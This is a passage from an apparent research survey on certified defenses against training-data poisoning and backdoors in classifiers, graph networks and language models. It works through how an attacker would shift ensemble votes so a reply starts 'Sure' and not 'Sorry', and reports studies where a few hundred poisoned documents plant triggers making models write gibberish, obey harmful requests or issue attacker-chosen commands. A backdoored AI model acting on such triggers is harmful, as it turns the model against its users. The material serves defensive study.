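The method measures triggers by Damerau–Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighboring symbols needed to turn one text into another. Changing "good film" to "good cf film" takes three edits if the symbols are characters (two letters and a space) and one if they are words.

A radius in edits limits how much the attacker can alter the test text, not how many training examples they can poison, so it can't be converted into a poisoned fraction. The defender doesn't need access to the poisoned pretraining data. If the model labels a text correctly, the certificate guarantees that no trigger within the radius can change that label, however much poison the attacker used to plant it. But it offers no protection if the poison has already made the model mislabel the unaltered text.

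A certificate based on parameter noise can account for the amount of poison if the proof also tracks the poison's effect through training. *CRFL* (2021) does this for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. It follows the shared model from one training round to the next, and tests how certified robustness depends on the poisoned fraction, the number of attackers and the number of rounds. The experiments used handwritten characters and financial data rather than text.

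There is still little work on certified text defenses. Sun, Sen and Ruan (2024) called the area relatively unexplored in *CROWD*, which also uses smoothing to defend language models against backdoors. The more recent *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* again counts poisoned training examples, but for models that write text, where a certificate may have to cover a whole phrase instead of a single label.

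## What can be certified for text that a language model generates?

Voting among separately trained models can guarantee the first few words of a generated answer, or rule out one particular harmful answer. Ruling out a harmful answer often tolerates more poison, because the attacker has to make one chosen text win the vote rather than any other text. The 1/(2*s*) ceiling still applies to both guarantees, since an attacker who controls more than half of the slices can dictate every word.

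The strongest published result tolerates poisoning of up to 0.5% of the fine-tuning data, on the narrow task of choosing a software tool. For open-ended replies, the certificates tolerate less than 0.006%. Both figures hold only if nobody poisoned the pretraining data.

### Why a classifier's certificate isn't enough

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each from a fixed vocabulary based on the prompt and the text so far. Each step is therefore a classification with tens of thousands of classes. Base models trained on separate slices can vote on the next token, and DPA's formula gives a radius for that vote.

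But this radius assumes that the earlier tokens stay the same. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) gives the example of a laboratory instruction that starts "Add 2.3g of CuSO4". If poison changes "Add" to "Pipette", the models vote on the amount after a different beginning and might not agree on 2.3 grams, so the radius calculated for the original sentence no longer applies.

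One could instead treat each complete answer as a class. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 4 × 10³⁷ answers of eight tokens, and models that agree on the content will often word it differently. *SMSR* (2026), a defense for the stored memory of AI agents, describes how this can let an attacker win the vote. If 17 clean models write 17 different sentences and three poisoned models all write the same one, the poisoned sentence wins with three votes, because each of the others gets only one.

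### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker define two guarantees for generated text. Stability at budget *m* means that no attack within that budget can change any token in a given stretch of the answer. Validity means that no such attack can make the model produce an output the developer has listed as harmful.

Suppose someone asks how to clean a kitchen counter, and the model's answer starts with "You should clean the surface". An attack that changes "You" to "To" breaks stability, even if the rest of the advice is just as good. It breaks validity only if the model then produces a listed phrase, such as a recommendation to mix bleach with ammonia.

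To certify that several consecutive tokens are stable, Ghitu and Wicker calculate a radius for each position as if the earlier tokens were fixed, and take the smallest. This is valid because an attacker within that budget can't change the first token, so the vote on the second token follows the same text as before. The attacker can't change the second token either, and the same reasoning applies to each later token. But one close vote lowers the radius for the whole sequence. The same poisoned examples can affect every position, so the attacker doesn't have to divide the budget among them.

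*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) had already dealt with this dependence in another setting, where the attacker corrupts documents that a model looks up while answering. Its proof follows every token that the attacker could cause at each step. Only one token is possible if the top token's lead is large, but there may be two if it is smaller, and the proof then follows both continuations. This gives a list of possible answers instead of a guarantee for one exact wording. *PRA-RAG* (2026) also certifies against corrupted documents, and neither certificate covers poisoned training data. The standard test in *PRA-RAG* poisons one of eight retrieved texts.

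### How an attacker would move votes to a chosen token

Ghitu and Wicker's method for certifying validity, Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), calculates the least poisoning needed to make a particular token win. Suppose 20 base models vote on the first token of a reply to a dangerous request. "Sorry" gets nine votes, "I" gets seven, "You" gets three and "Sure" gets one. Assume "Sorry" wins all ties.

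An attacker who only wants to change the answer can move votes from "Sorry" to "I". Moving one vote ties them at eight each, and "Sorry" still wins the tie. Moving a second puts "I" ahead nine to seven, so the stability radius is 1.

An attacker who wants the reply to start with "Sure" needs more votes for it. If the attacker took them all from "Sorry", "I" would still have too many votes for "Sure" to win. The attack that changes the fewest votes therefore takes them from "Sorry" until it is level with "I", then takes them from both equally, and gives every vote to "Sure".

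| Votes changed | Sorry | I | You | Sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Five changes produce only a tie, so the validity radius for "Sure" is 5. In general, if the target token *t* loses ties, forcing it takes at least *r* changed votes, where *r* is the smallest number that satisfies

Σ max(0, *n*(*c*) − *n*(*t*) − *r* + 1) ≤ *r*,

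with the sum running over all rivals *c*. The left side counts the votes that the rivals must lose to fall behind the target's new total of *n*(*t*) + *r*. Ghitu and Wicker report *r* itself as the radius, which is one more than the number of changes the certificate covers.

Certifying validity has no advantage if the target token is already the runner-up, because the attacker then needs as many votes to produce it as to change the output at all. It also has no advantage if the vote is unanimous, since every other token is then equally far behind. The gain is largest when several harmless tokens share the votes.

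To rule out a harmful phrase, Ghitu and Wicker feed the ensemble the beginning of the phrase and calculate how many changes would force its next token. They repeat this for each position and again take the smallest radius. This is stricter than necessary. An attacker who wants the whole phrase has to win the vote at every position, so the largest radius would also be a valid bound.

The developer has to list the harmful outputs in advance. A certificate against "mix bleach with ammonia" doesn't cover "combine ammonia and bleach", and nobody can list every wording of a dangerous instruction.

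### Whole phrases and conversations

Voting at every token is slow because each model needs the result before it generates the next token. Ghitu and Wicker instead have each model generate several tokens on its own, then vote on the whole phrase. With five-token phrases, certifying validity took about a fifth of the computation and gave similar guarantees. Longer phrases would save more computation, but the votes would be more likely to split among different wordings.

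Later phrases in the replies were more stable than early ones. Ghitu and Wicker found that this happened because the models tended to give a stock apology or stop answering. They add that the effect grows as the slices get smaller. High stability late in a reply therefore doesn't mean that a long, useful answer would be stable.

A conversation can make the attacker's task harder. If the user responds to the bleach advice with "Are you sure?", the attack fails unless the next answer is harmful too. One poisoned training set has to produce both answers, and the best slices to attack for the first answer may not be the best for the second. Ghitu and Wicker use mixed-integer programming to calculate how many prompts a single attack could affect, much as Chen and colleagues did for image classifiers.

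### Choosing a tool

Ghitu and Wicker's largest test concerned AI agents, which call external tools such as search engines or calendars. They divided 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 slices of 100. They then fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, on each slice using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. In one version they adapted all 16 layers, and in another only the last three.

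| Version | Chose the correct tool | Median radius | Fraction of the training set | Response time on one graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 40% | – | – | 0.3 seconds |
| All layers adapted | 67% | 249 | 0.5% | 150 seconds |
| Last three layers adapted | 54% | 163 | 0.33% | about 25 seconds |

The maximum certificate with 500 slices is 250, so in the median case almost all the models chose the same tool. With slices of similar size, DPA's base models on CIFAR-10 were right only about a quarter to a third of the time. The tool-calling models could agree after training on 100 examples because they had already learned to process the requests during pretraining.

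The median radius includes cases where the ensemble agreed on the wrong tool. At least half of the test cases had a radius of 249 or more, and the ensemble chose the correct tool in 67% of cases, so at least 17% had both. The true share could be much higher.

The test also doesn't show how much TPA improves on DPA. Ghitu and Wicker treated every other tool as a harmful output, so the attacker could aim for whichever was easiest to reach, normally the runner-up. The two methods give essentially the same radius for the runner-up. Treating only a few dangerous tools as harmful, such as one that deletes files, would test the difference better.

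The response time is 150 seconds because the 500 models run one after another. Running them in parallel on enough processors would bring the time back to 0.3 seconds but take the same amount of computation. Adapting only the last three layers is faster, presumably because the models can share the calculations of the first 13. Training was less of an obstacle. Ghitu and Wicker report that one processor could train and deploy the whole ensemble in under two hours.

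### Open-ended replies

In a second test, Ghitu and Wicker used preference training, in which a model learns which of two replies to prefer. They trained ensembles of 20 models from three small language models on HH-RLHF, a set of reply pairs from the AI company Anthropic. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of the HH-RLHF training set as 160,800 pairs. At that size, each model's slice would hold 8,040 pairs, and the largest budget tested, nine changes, would be 0.0056% of the data.

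The table shows the share of prompts whose first token was certified as stable, and the average number of tokens certified from the start of the reply. The run-off is the two-round voting method from Rezaei and colleagues.

| Model | Vote | First token, 1 change | First token, 5 changes | First token, 9 changes | Length, 1 change | Length, 5 changes | Length, 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
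| OLMo-1B | DPA | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% | 6.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| OLMo-1B | Run-off | 100% | 96.3% | 62.0% | 8.1 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | DPA | 86.3% | 45.2% | 9.6% | 5.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma2-2B | Run-off | 100% | 90.6% | 42.4% | 8.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | DPA | 91.8% | 67.4% | 22.5% | 6.3 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Run-off | 100% | 94.8% | 53.9% | 8.0 | 4.5 | 1.3 |

The first token matters because many attacks on chatbots work by changing it, for example from "Sorry" to "Sure". But even one poisoned pair in 160,800 limits the certified text to about eight tokens, roughly half a sentence.

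The run-off helped far more here than it did on images. A reply can begin in many reasonable ways, so a plain vote probably loses more votes to tokens that come third or lower, and the run-off can recover those votes. The models also picked their tokens with some randomness, which could have scattered the votes further.

For validity, the harmful output was the more helpful but potentially unsafe reply in each pair. With nine changes, TPA ruled out the first token of that reply for 55% of prompts with OLMo, 26% with Gemma and 39% with Qwen. On average, it ruled out the first eight or nine tokens of the unsafe reply, compared with 20 to 25 with one change. TPA used plain voting. Adding a run-off might improve it, because with Gemma the run-off certified that 42% of first tokens couldn't change and therefore couldn't become harmful.

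Ghitu and Wicker also certified prompts jointly in batches of 100, and report that 93% to 99% of first tokens were valid at a budget of nine. These figures look too high. With Gemma, TPA failed to certify 34% of prompts individually at a budget of only seven. Under the proof's assumptions, an attacker who controlled nine randomly chosen slices would on average succeed on more than half of those prompts. A correct joint certificate therefore couldn't exceed about 83%, but the reported figure is 95.5%. An error in the published formula might explain the difference. The formula treats slices that don't vote for the target as impossible to change, whereas in the proof the slices that can't be changed are those that already vote for it.

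### An attack with 10% poison

The same ensembles resisted an actual attack that used far more poison than the certificates cover. The attack, from *PoisonBench*, rewrites the preferred replies to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and adds "What do you think?" to the prompts as a trigger. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of the pairs, or roughly 16,000, which put about 800 in every slice.

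The experiments compared how often poisoned and clean models mentioned the chosen subject after the trigger. With OLMo as the model and Tesla as the subject, poisoning raised the rate by 48.9 percentage points in a single undefended model and by 5.7 points in the ensemble. With Qwen and immigration, the increases were 40.5 and 2.9 points. The ensemble had the smaller increase in all 24 comparisons, which covered three models, four subjects and two levels of randomness.

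Voting can suppress a backdoor even when every slice contains poison. If each model mentions Tesla in a third of its replies, and at different places, the word will rarely get the most votes at any one place. But each model in the ensemble trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so it may have learned the backdoor less thoroughly. Testing a single model trained for 250 steps would have shown how much of the improvement came from voting.

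The strength of this attack also depends heavily on the training setup. When Fu and colleagues poisoned only 3% of the same dataset, mentions of Tesla rose by 58.9 points in Qwen1.5-4B but only 0.8 points in OLMo-1B. In Ghitu and Wicker's undefended models, with 10% poison, mentions rose by at most 31.1 points for Qwen and at least 34.2 for OLMo. An attacker who knew about the ensemble could also design the poison to make the models mention Tesla at the same place.

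### Other stages of training and triggers

All of these certificates start from a pretrained model and assume that its training data were clean. The certificates for preference training also do not cover the preceding stage, in which a developer fine-tunes the model on example replies. Poison can be much more effective at that earlier stage. When Fu and colleagues moved their attack to the fine-tuning stage, its average success against a small model called Phi-2 rose from 3.6% to 86.4%.

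Some newer training methods have no human preference labels to poison. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of reinforcement learning in which a fixed rule scores the model's answers. An attacker could still poison the other training stages.

Like DPA's certificates for images, these hold the input fixed, so they don't treat triggers as a separate power of the attacker.

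### Accepting only answers that several models could have written

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a guarantee that doesn't require a list of harmful outputs. Their method uses *k* models and assumes that at least *q* of them are safe, without knowing which. It picks a model at random, lets it write a complete answer, and calculates how likely each of the *k* models was to write that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to

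(average of the *q* lowest likelihoods) / (average of all *k* likelihoods).

If it rejects *R* answers in a row, it returns no answer. This limit keeps the chance of a harmful answer to at most *R* times the average chance for the *q* safest models. Suppose two of three models are clean and each would give a harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts. With *R* = 10, the risk is at most one in 10,000, whatever the third model does.

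Kalai and colleagues point out that this can stop backdoors, because an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than *k* − *q* models. One could apply the method to models trained on separate slices, where *m* poisoned examples corrupt at most *m* models. The bound requires only one clean model, so it could hold until the attacker had poisoned every slice, which would double the ceiling from 1/(2*s*) to about 1/*s*. But an attacker who controls most of the models could stop the system from answering.

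Even clean language models often give very different probabilities to the same long answer, so consensus sampling may reject almost everything. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) taught two models to end replies with a joke, but taught each a different unwanted opening word, and the method rejected every answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the method so that it sometimes returns one of the best rejected answers instead of none.

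Narang and colleagues instead look for agreement at each token. In the simplest version, they give each possible token the lowest probability that any model assigns to it, then rescale the probabilities to add up to one. A token that only one model favors therefore gets little weight. They use this rule to write new replies to all the training prompts, then train a single new model on those replies. In the joke test, the new model kept the joke in 94% of replies and never used either unwanted opening in 320 replies.

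This avoids running many models for every token. But DPA's proof doesn't apply to the final model, just as it didn't apply to the single classifier that Gupta and Krishna trained on an ensemble's votes.

Narang and colleagues also consider an attacker who controls an entire source of training data, such as one of several vendors. A certificate that covers nine poisoned examples is of little use if one vendor supplies thousands and a hash function spreads them over all the slices. If each vendor's data went into a separate slice, a vote certificate could cover a number of dishonest vendors instead of a number of poisoned examples. With five vendors and a unanimous vote, it would cover two dishonest vendors, however many examples they supplied.

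## How does the limit compare across kinds of data?

Certified fractions range from 0.018% for CIFAR-10 photographs to 5% or more for small citation graphs. Most of this variation comes from how many examples each base model needs and how tightly the proof restricts the attacker. The number of classes matters less, and it makes little difference whether the data are discrete, like words, or continuous, like pixels.

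The highest percentages can cover very few examples. In one graph experiment, 5% of the training set is a single label.

### Malware detection with triggers

DPA's proof holds the test input fixed, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adds a trigger to that input. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) adds a second proof for each base model. The developer trains one model per slice, as in DPA. For each test input, an existing verification method, CROWN-IBP, then bounds what each model could output if an attacker changed the input within a stated limit. A model passes if the bounds show that no such change can alter its vote. A model that fails still votes, but the proof assumes that the attacker controls it.

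Let *N*₁ be the number of passing models that vote for the winner, *N*₂ the number of passing models that vote for the runner-up, and *N*₃ the number of models that fail. The certified radius is

⌊(*N*₁ − *N*₂ − *N*₃ − *t*) / 2⌋,

where *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. If the result is negative, there is no certificate even for clean training data.

In the earlier dog photograph example, dog had 28 votes, cat had 12, and DPA's radius was 7. If three of the dog voters and two of the cat voters fail the check, the radius is ⌊(25 − 10 − 5 − 1)/2⌋ = 4. The certificate then covers fewer poisoned images but also covers triggers.

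The published formula has a gap when there are more than two classes, because it considers only the class with the second-most votes, and a third class can have more passing voters. If all 12 cat voters failed and all four deer voters passed, the attacker would do better to aim for deer. A safe version would use the largest *N*₂ among all rivals. The problem doesn't arise in malware detection, which has only two classes.

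The malware test used EMBER, a set of 600,000 training programs with 2,351 features each. The attacker changed up to three features in 600 harmless programs (0.1% of the set) so that the classifier would learn to associate the new values with harmless programs. Malware with the same values then got past an undefended classifier 66.4% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues trained 3,000 models, each on a slice of 200 programs. Altering a program counts as a deletion and an insertion, so the certificate needs a radius of 1,200. At least 2,700 of the 3,000 models must therefore vote for the same class and pass the trigger check. The table shows how often that happened.

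| Test programs | Correct and certified | Wrong but certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware with the trigger | 21.4% | 1.2% | 77.4% |
| Malware without the trigger | 34.4% | 0.7% | 64.9% |
| Harmless programs | 53.9% | 5.2% | 41.0% |

The reported drop in the attack's success rate, from 66.4% to 1.2%, comes partly from leaving out answers that the ensemble couldn't certify. If the ensemble had to answer every time, 25.5% of the malware with triggers would get through. That is still better than the best of the five empirical defenses tested, which let 36.3% through.

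DPA certified 24.9% of the malware with triggers as harmless, compared with 2.0% of the malware without them. Since these answers are certified, an ensemble trained on clean data would have given the same answers.

A defense called FPA divides the features, rather than the programs, among its models, much as TextGuard divides words. It certified 34.3% of the malware correctly when all the poisoned programs had the same trigger, which is better than PECAN. When the attacker used three different triggers, FPA's figure fell to 13.1%, below PECAN's 27.0%.

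PECAN works only with small networks, because its verification method, CROWN-IBP, fails more often on deep ones. A stronger method took 42 minutes to check 100 larger networks on one small photograph.

### Predicting numbers

Models that predict a number, such as a house price, have no classes to vote on, so Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, use the median of the base models' predictions. An attacker who controls a single prediction can move an average by any amount, but would need to control about half of the predictions to move the median that far.

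The developer first chooses an acceptable range for the prediction. Suppose seven models, each trained on its own slice, predict prices of 290, 300, 305, 310, 315, 320 and 360 thousand dollars. The median is 310, and the developer wants to guarantee that it stays at or below 330. Because the median is the fourth-lowest value, it stays within that limit as long as at least four predictions do. Six currently do, so an attacker can corrupt any two models without pushing the median above 330, and the radius is 2.

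Each model in effect casts a two-class vote on whether the price is above 330. For an odd number of models *T*, the radius is the number of predictions within the limit minus (*T* + 1)/2. A lower limit works the same way, and the radius for a range is the smaller of the two limits' radii. The radius can't exceed (*T* − 1)/2, so the ceiling of about 1/(2*s*) applies here too.

A wider range gives a larger radius. If the developer also wanted the price to stay at or above 302, only five predictions would be high enough and the radius would fall to 1. A radius for a numerical prediction therefore means little without the range.

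Hammoudeh and Lowd also calculate how many changes each base model can withstand, instead of assuming that one change can corrupt it. In the house-price example, the attacker has to push three models' predictions above 330. If that takes at least five changes per model, the certificate covers 14 changes rather than 2.

In experiments across regression and classification datasets, the best results guaranteed the accuracy of 50% of test predictions with 1% of the training set corrupted, and 30% with 4% corrupted. These results apply to an attacker who can only delete examples. An attacker who can also insert fake records might need fewer changes.

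### Graphs with a few known labels

In a citation graph, each node is a paper and each link is a citation. A typical task is to predict every paper's topic when only a few are labeled. Graph neural networks do this by combining each paper's features with those of the papers linked to it. With so few labels, one wrong label can greatly reduce accuracy. In a small social network of karate club members, flipping a single label reduced a graph neural network's accuracy by 50%.

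Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, calculate the worst case for such attacks. They use the neural tangent kernel, a table of numbers *Q*ᵢⱼ that measure how strongly training on node *j* affects the network's output for node *i*. If the network is extremely wide and uses a particular training objective, it makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM) that uses *Q* as its measure of similarity. With two classes, labeled +1 and −1, the prediction for a test node *t* is the sign of

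Σ *y*ᵢ *α*ᵢ *Q*ₜᵢ,

where the sum runs over the labeled nodes, *y*ᵢ is a node's label and *α*ᵢ is the weight that training gives it.

Flipping a label changes *y*ᵢ and can also change all the weights, but the weights of a trained SVM satisfy a known set of conditions. Sabanayagam and colleagues turn these conditions into a mixed-integer program that searches over all allowed label flips and the resulting models. If no allowed set of flips changes the sign of the prediction, the prediction is safe. The answer is exact for an infinitely wide network and holds with high probability for a sufficiently wide one.

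The program needs three yes-or-no variables per label, and the time to solve it can grow exponentially with the number of labels. Most of the experiments therefore used only ten labels per class. One experiment used the two largest topics in Cora-ML, a citation graph of machine-learning papers. With one of the 20 labels flipped (5%), the best graph network had a certified accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 22.7% for a network that ignored the links. With four flipped (20%), no prediction could be certified on its own.

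Sabanayagam and colleagues also calculated how many predictions a single set of flips could change. With four flips, more than 40% of the predictions were certain to stay the same, although some of these may already have been wrong. The guaranteed share hardly fell between three and six flips, and the researchers don't know why.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* shows how to avoid the slow search. If the training objective limits the weights strongly enough, they all reach the same maximum whatever the labels are. The prediction is then the sign of Σ *y*ᵢ*Q*ₜᵢ, a vote among all training examples, weighted by their similarity to the test input. The attacker's best strategy is to flip the most influential labels first, so the number of flips needed to change the prediction is easy to calculate. With this method, a single wide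 network still had some certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the training set, while the label-only version of DPA had none beyond 500.

### How a poisoned node reaches its neighbors

An attacker might instead alter a paper's features, such as the text of its abstract. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam et al., 2024) extends the kernel method to this case.

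In a common type of graph network with one hidden layer, features spread along the links twice. The kernel compares nodes after averaging each node's features with those of its neighbors, then averages the results over neighbors again. Altering one node's features can therefore affect the kernel values of every node up to two links away. Each average also dilutes the change. If an average weights ten nodes equally, a change to one of them shrinks to a tenth of its size.

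To get a certificate, Gosch and colleagues limit how far the attacker may move each poisoned node's features and calculate the lowest and highest value each kernel entry could then have. A mixed-integer program looks for the worst case within these bounds. Unlike the label certificate, this one isn't exact, because it lets the kernel entries vary independently even though they all depend on the same features. In simulated attacks, the certificates were close to the true limit for small changes and looser for large ones.

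The method gave certificates on two citation and web-page graphs even when the attacker could slightly alter all 20 labeled nodes. If the attacker could alter those nodes in any way, no certificate would be possible. The certificates also cover attacks on unlabeled nodes, whose features affect a graph network by spreading to labeled nodes. When the changes to unlabeled nodes were small, most graph networks still had higher certified accuracy than a network that ignored the links and so couldn't be affected by the attack.

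In artificial graphs, adding links raised certified accuracy against small changes but lowered it against large ones. Averaging over more neighbors may hide a small change, while a large change can do more harm if it reaches more nodes.

Certificates that use a model's inner workings are easier to find for simpler models. Gosch and colleagues list earlier certificates of this kind for nearest neighbors, naive Bayes classifiers and decision trees. A decision tree learns by repeatedly choosing the question that best separates the classes. Drews and co-authors (2020) and Meyer and co-authors (2021) certify decision trees using abstract interpretation, which follows many possible training outcomes at once, much as Abstract Gradient Training does with intervals.

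### Dividing a graph into slices

Voting can handle larger graphs, but each slice soon has too few labels as the number of slices grows. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* tested voting on the full Cora-ML graph, which has 2,810 papers in seven topics. With 281 slices, each base model gets about four labels, too few to cover all seven topics. Even with 80 slices, the ensemble's accuracy was only about 40%, compared with 78.8% for a single network.

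The solution was to have each base model create more labels. It spreads the labels in its slice along the links, trains a network on the result, and adds that network's most confident predictions as labels. The features and links are trusted, so a flipped label still affects only one slice. The extra labels raised accuracy to roughly 70–80%. With 843 training labels in 80 slices, the ceiling is 40 flips, or 4.7% of the labels.

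If the attacker can add or remove links, the developer has to divide the links instead. With more than 50 slices, each slice has hardly any links left. A network that ignores links is immune to this attack and reaches 74.0% accuracy on Cora-ML, so a certificate is useful only if it does better. Letting each base model add links between papers that probably share a topic made 800 slices workable. With 800 slices, the defense can tolerate changes to at most 400 of the 7,981 links, or 5.0%.

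Defending against both attacks together is much harder. The smaller graphs then allow only about ten slices, and certified accuracy is almost zero against even one change.

### The certificates side by side

Only the three rows without an asterisk in the table are directly comparable, because they use the same defense, allow the same attacks and give the radius at the same certified accuracy. The other rows assume a more restricted attacker, rely on trusted data, or give the radius at a different certified accuracy. The first seven rows cover voting among separate slices and are ordered by slice size.

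| Data and defense | Classes | Training set size | Examples per base model | What the attacker may do | Certified radius | Fraction | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DPA | 10 | 60,000 | 20 | insert, delete | 509 | 0.85% | 50% |
| Toxic texts (HSOL), DPA* | 2 | 5,823 | 29 | insert a trigger word and relabel | 58 | 1% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-10, label-only DPA* | 10 | 50,000 | 50 | relabel | 392 | 0.78% | 50% |
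| Tool-calling, TPA* | 150 | 50,000 | 100 | change fine-tuning examples | 249 | 0.5% | at least 17% |
| Malware, PECAN* | 2 | 600,000 | 200 | alter programs, and three features of the test program | 600 | 0.1% | 34% of malware, 54% of harmless programs |
| German traffic signs, DPA | 43 | 39,209 | 784 | insert, delete | 20 | 0.051% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, DPA | 10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | insert, delete | 9 | 0.018% | 50% |
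| MNIST 1s and 7s, bagging with noise* | 2 | 13,007 | 100 | move training images and the test image by up to 1 | 260 | 2% | over 45% |
| Numerical and other data, Hammoudeh and Lowd* | varies | varies | varies | delete | varies | 1% | up to 50% |
| Cora-ML labels, kernel* | 2 | 20 | 20 | relabel | 1 | 5% | 79.1% |
| Cora-ML features, kernel* | 2 | 20 | 20 | alter features slightly | 20 | 100% | above 0% |

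### Which factor explains the differences?

Among the voting defenses, the certified fraction falls as slices get larger, except in the text row, where the 1% applies to only 12.4% of the texts. MNIST's certified fraction is 47 times CIFAR-10's, and its slices are one-fiftieth the size. At the median, the winning class leads by about a third of the votes on both datasets, so slice size accounts for nearly the whole difference.

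This pattern is partly arithmetic, because the certified fraction is about *g*/(2*s*), where *g* is the winner's lead as a share of the votes and *s* is the slice size. But the formula doesn't determine the best slice size, which depends on how many examples a base model needs. For the three comparable rows, the table uses the tested slice size with the largest median radius.

The number of classes alone is a poor predictor of the certified fraction. Traffic signs have 43 classes and a higher certified fraction than CIFAR-10, which has ten. The tool-calling ensemble chose among 150 tools and still did better than the malware ensemble, which had two classes. The number of classes matters mainly because a model without prior knowledge needs at least one example of each, as the graph with four labels per slice shows. A slice of 100 examples can't cover 150 tools either, but the language model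 already chose the right tool 40% of the time before any fine-tuning.

The highest fractions in the table come from limiting what the attacker can do. If the attacker can change only labels, voting tolerates more poisoning, mostly because the slices can be smaller. On CIFAR-10, they are 20 times smaller, and the winner's lead also roughly doubles. Limiting the size of each change instead lets a proof tolerate poisoned examples in a model's training data. In the extreme case, every labeled node in the graph can be poisoned.

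Small training sets also make percentages look large. With 20 labels, the smallest nonzero radius is one label, or 5%. In the CIFAR-10 training set, 5% is 2,500 images.

Whether the data are discrete explains very little of the difference in certified fractions. Digits and photographs both consist of pixels, yet they have the highest and lowest certified fractions of the three comparable rows. Discreteness could matter more for defenses that add noise, but even there the task seems more important. BagFlip could randomize 20% of the values in MNIST images, but only 5% in CIFAR-10 images and malware, while keeping the models accurate.

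Slice size matters much less when a proof uses the inner workings of the base models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* divided the CIFAR-10 labels into ten slices of 5,000. Counting votes alone could certify a prediction against at most five flipped labels. Calculating how many flips each model can withstand gave a median of 219 among correctly classified images. With 1,000 slices of 50, the median was 173.

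## Are the certified limits large enough to stop real attacks?

Certified limits are too small to stop real attacks on pretraining. About 250 poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor in a language model, even among hundreds of billions of tokens of clean text. To certify against 250 documents, a voting defense would have to split the text among so many base models that each would have too little to learn from. For fine-tuning, certificates sometimes cover more poison than known attacks need, because a pretrained model can learn a task from a small share of the fine-tuning data.

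The poisoned fraction poorly predicts how hard such backdoors are to plant. In some experiments, adding clean data made a backdoor stronger. One proposed defense limits how long an attacker can act instead of how much data they can poison.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random.

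The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the output's perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The researchers tested nothing between 100 and 250, so 250 isn't an exact threshold.

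The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model with the standard amount of text. The attack worked about equally well in both cases, even though the fractions differed by a factor of about 20.

The pattern also held for a second behavior, switching from English to German. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned fraction from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same batch made each one less effective, perhaps because the model has to learn the behavior over several separate updates.

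Fine-tuning gave similar results. When the researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the attack succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest set but less than 0.1% of the largest. The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The researchers also taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and a hundredfold increase in clean data again made little difference.

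### Harder behaviors and later training

Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish, which is an easy behavior to plant, and did so before any of the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer's command line. The backdoor was meant to make an agent issue a command the attacker had chosen.

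The researchers counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. When the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, the success rate after all the clean training was 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for 1.7 billion, and 92.7% for 4 billion. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, even the largest model reached only 10.5%.

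Hu and colleagues then reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, and the rare-string trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. The 2,500 documents were ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, but they were shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so the total poisoned text was similar (about 500,000 tokens, compared with 420,000). The number of documents an attacker needs therefore depends on the behavior and on how much clean training follows.

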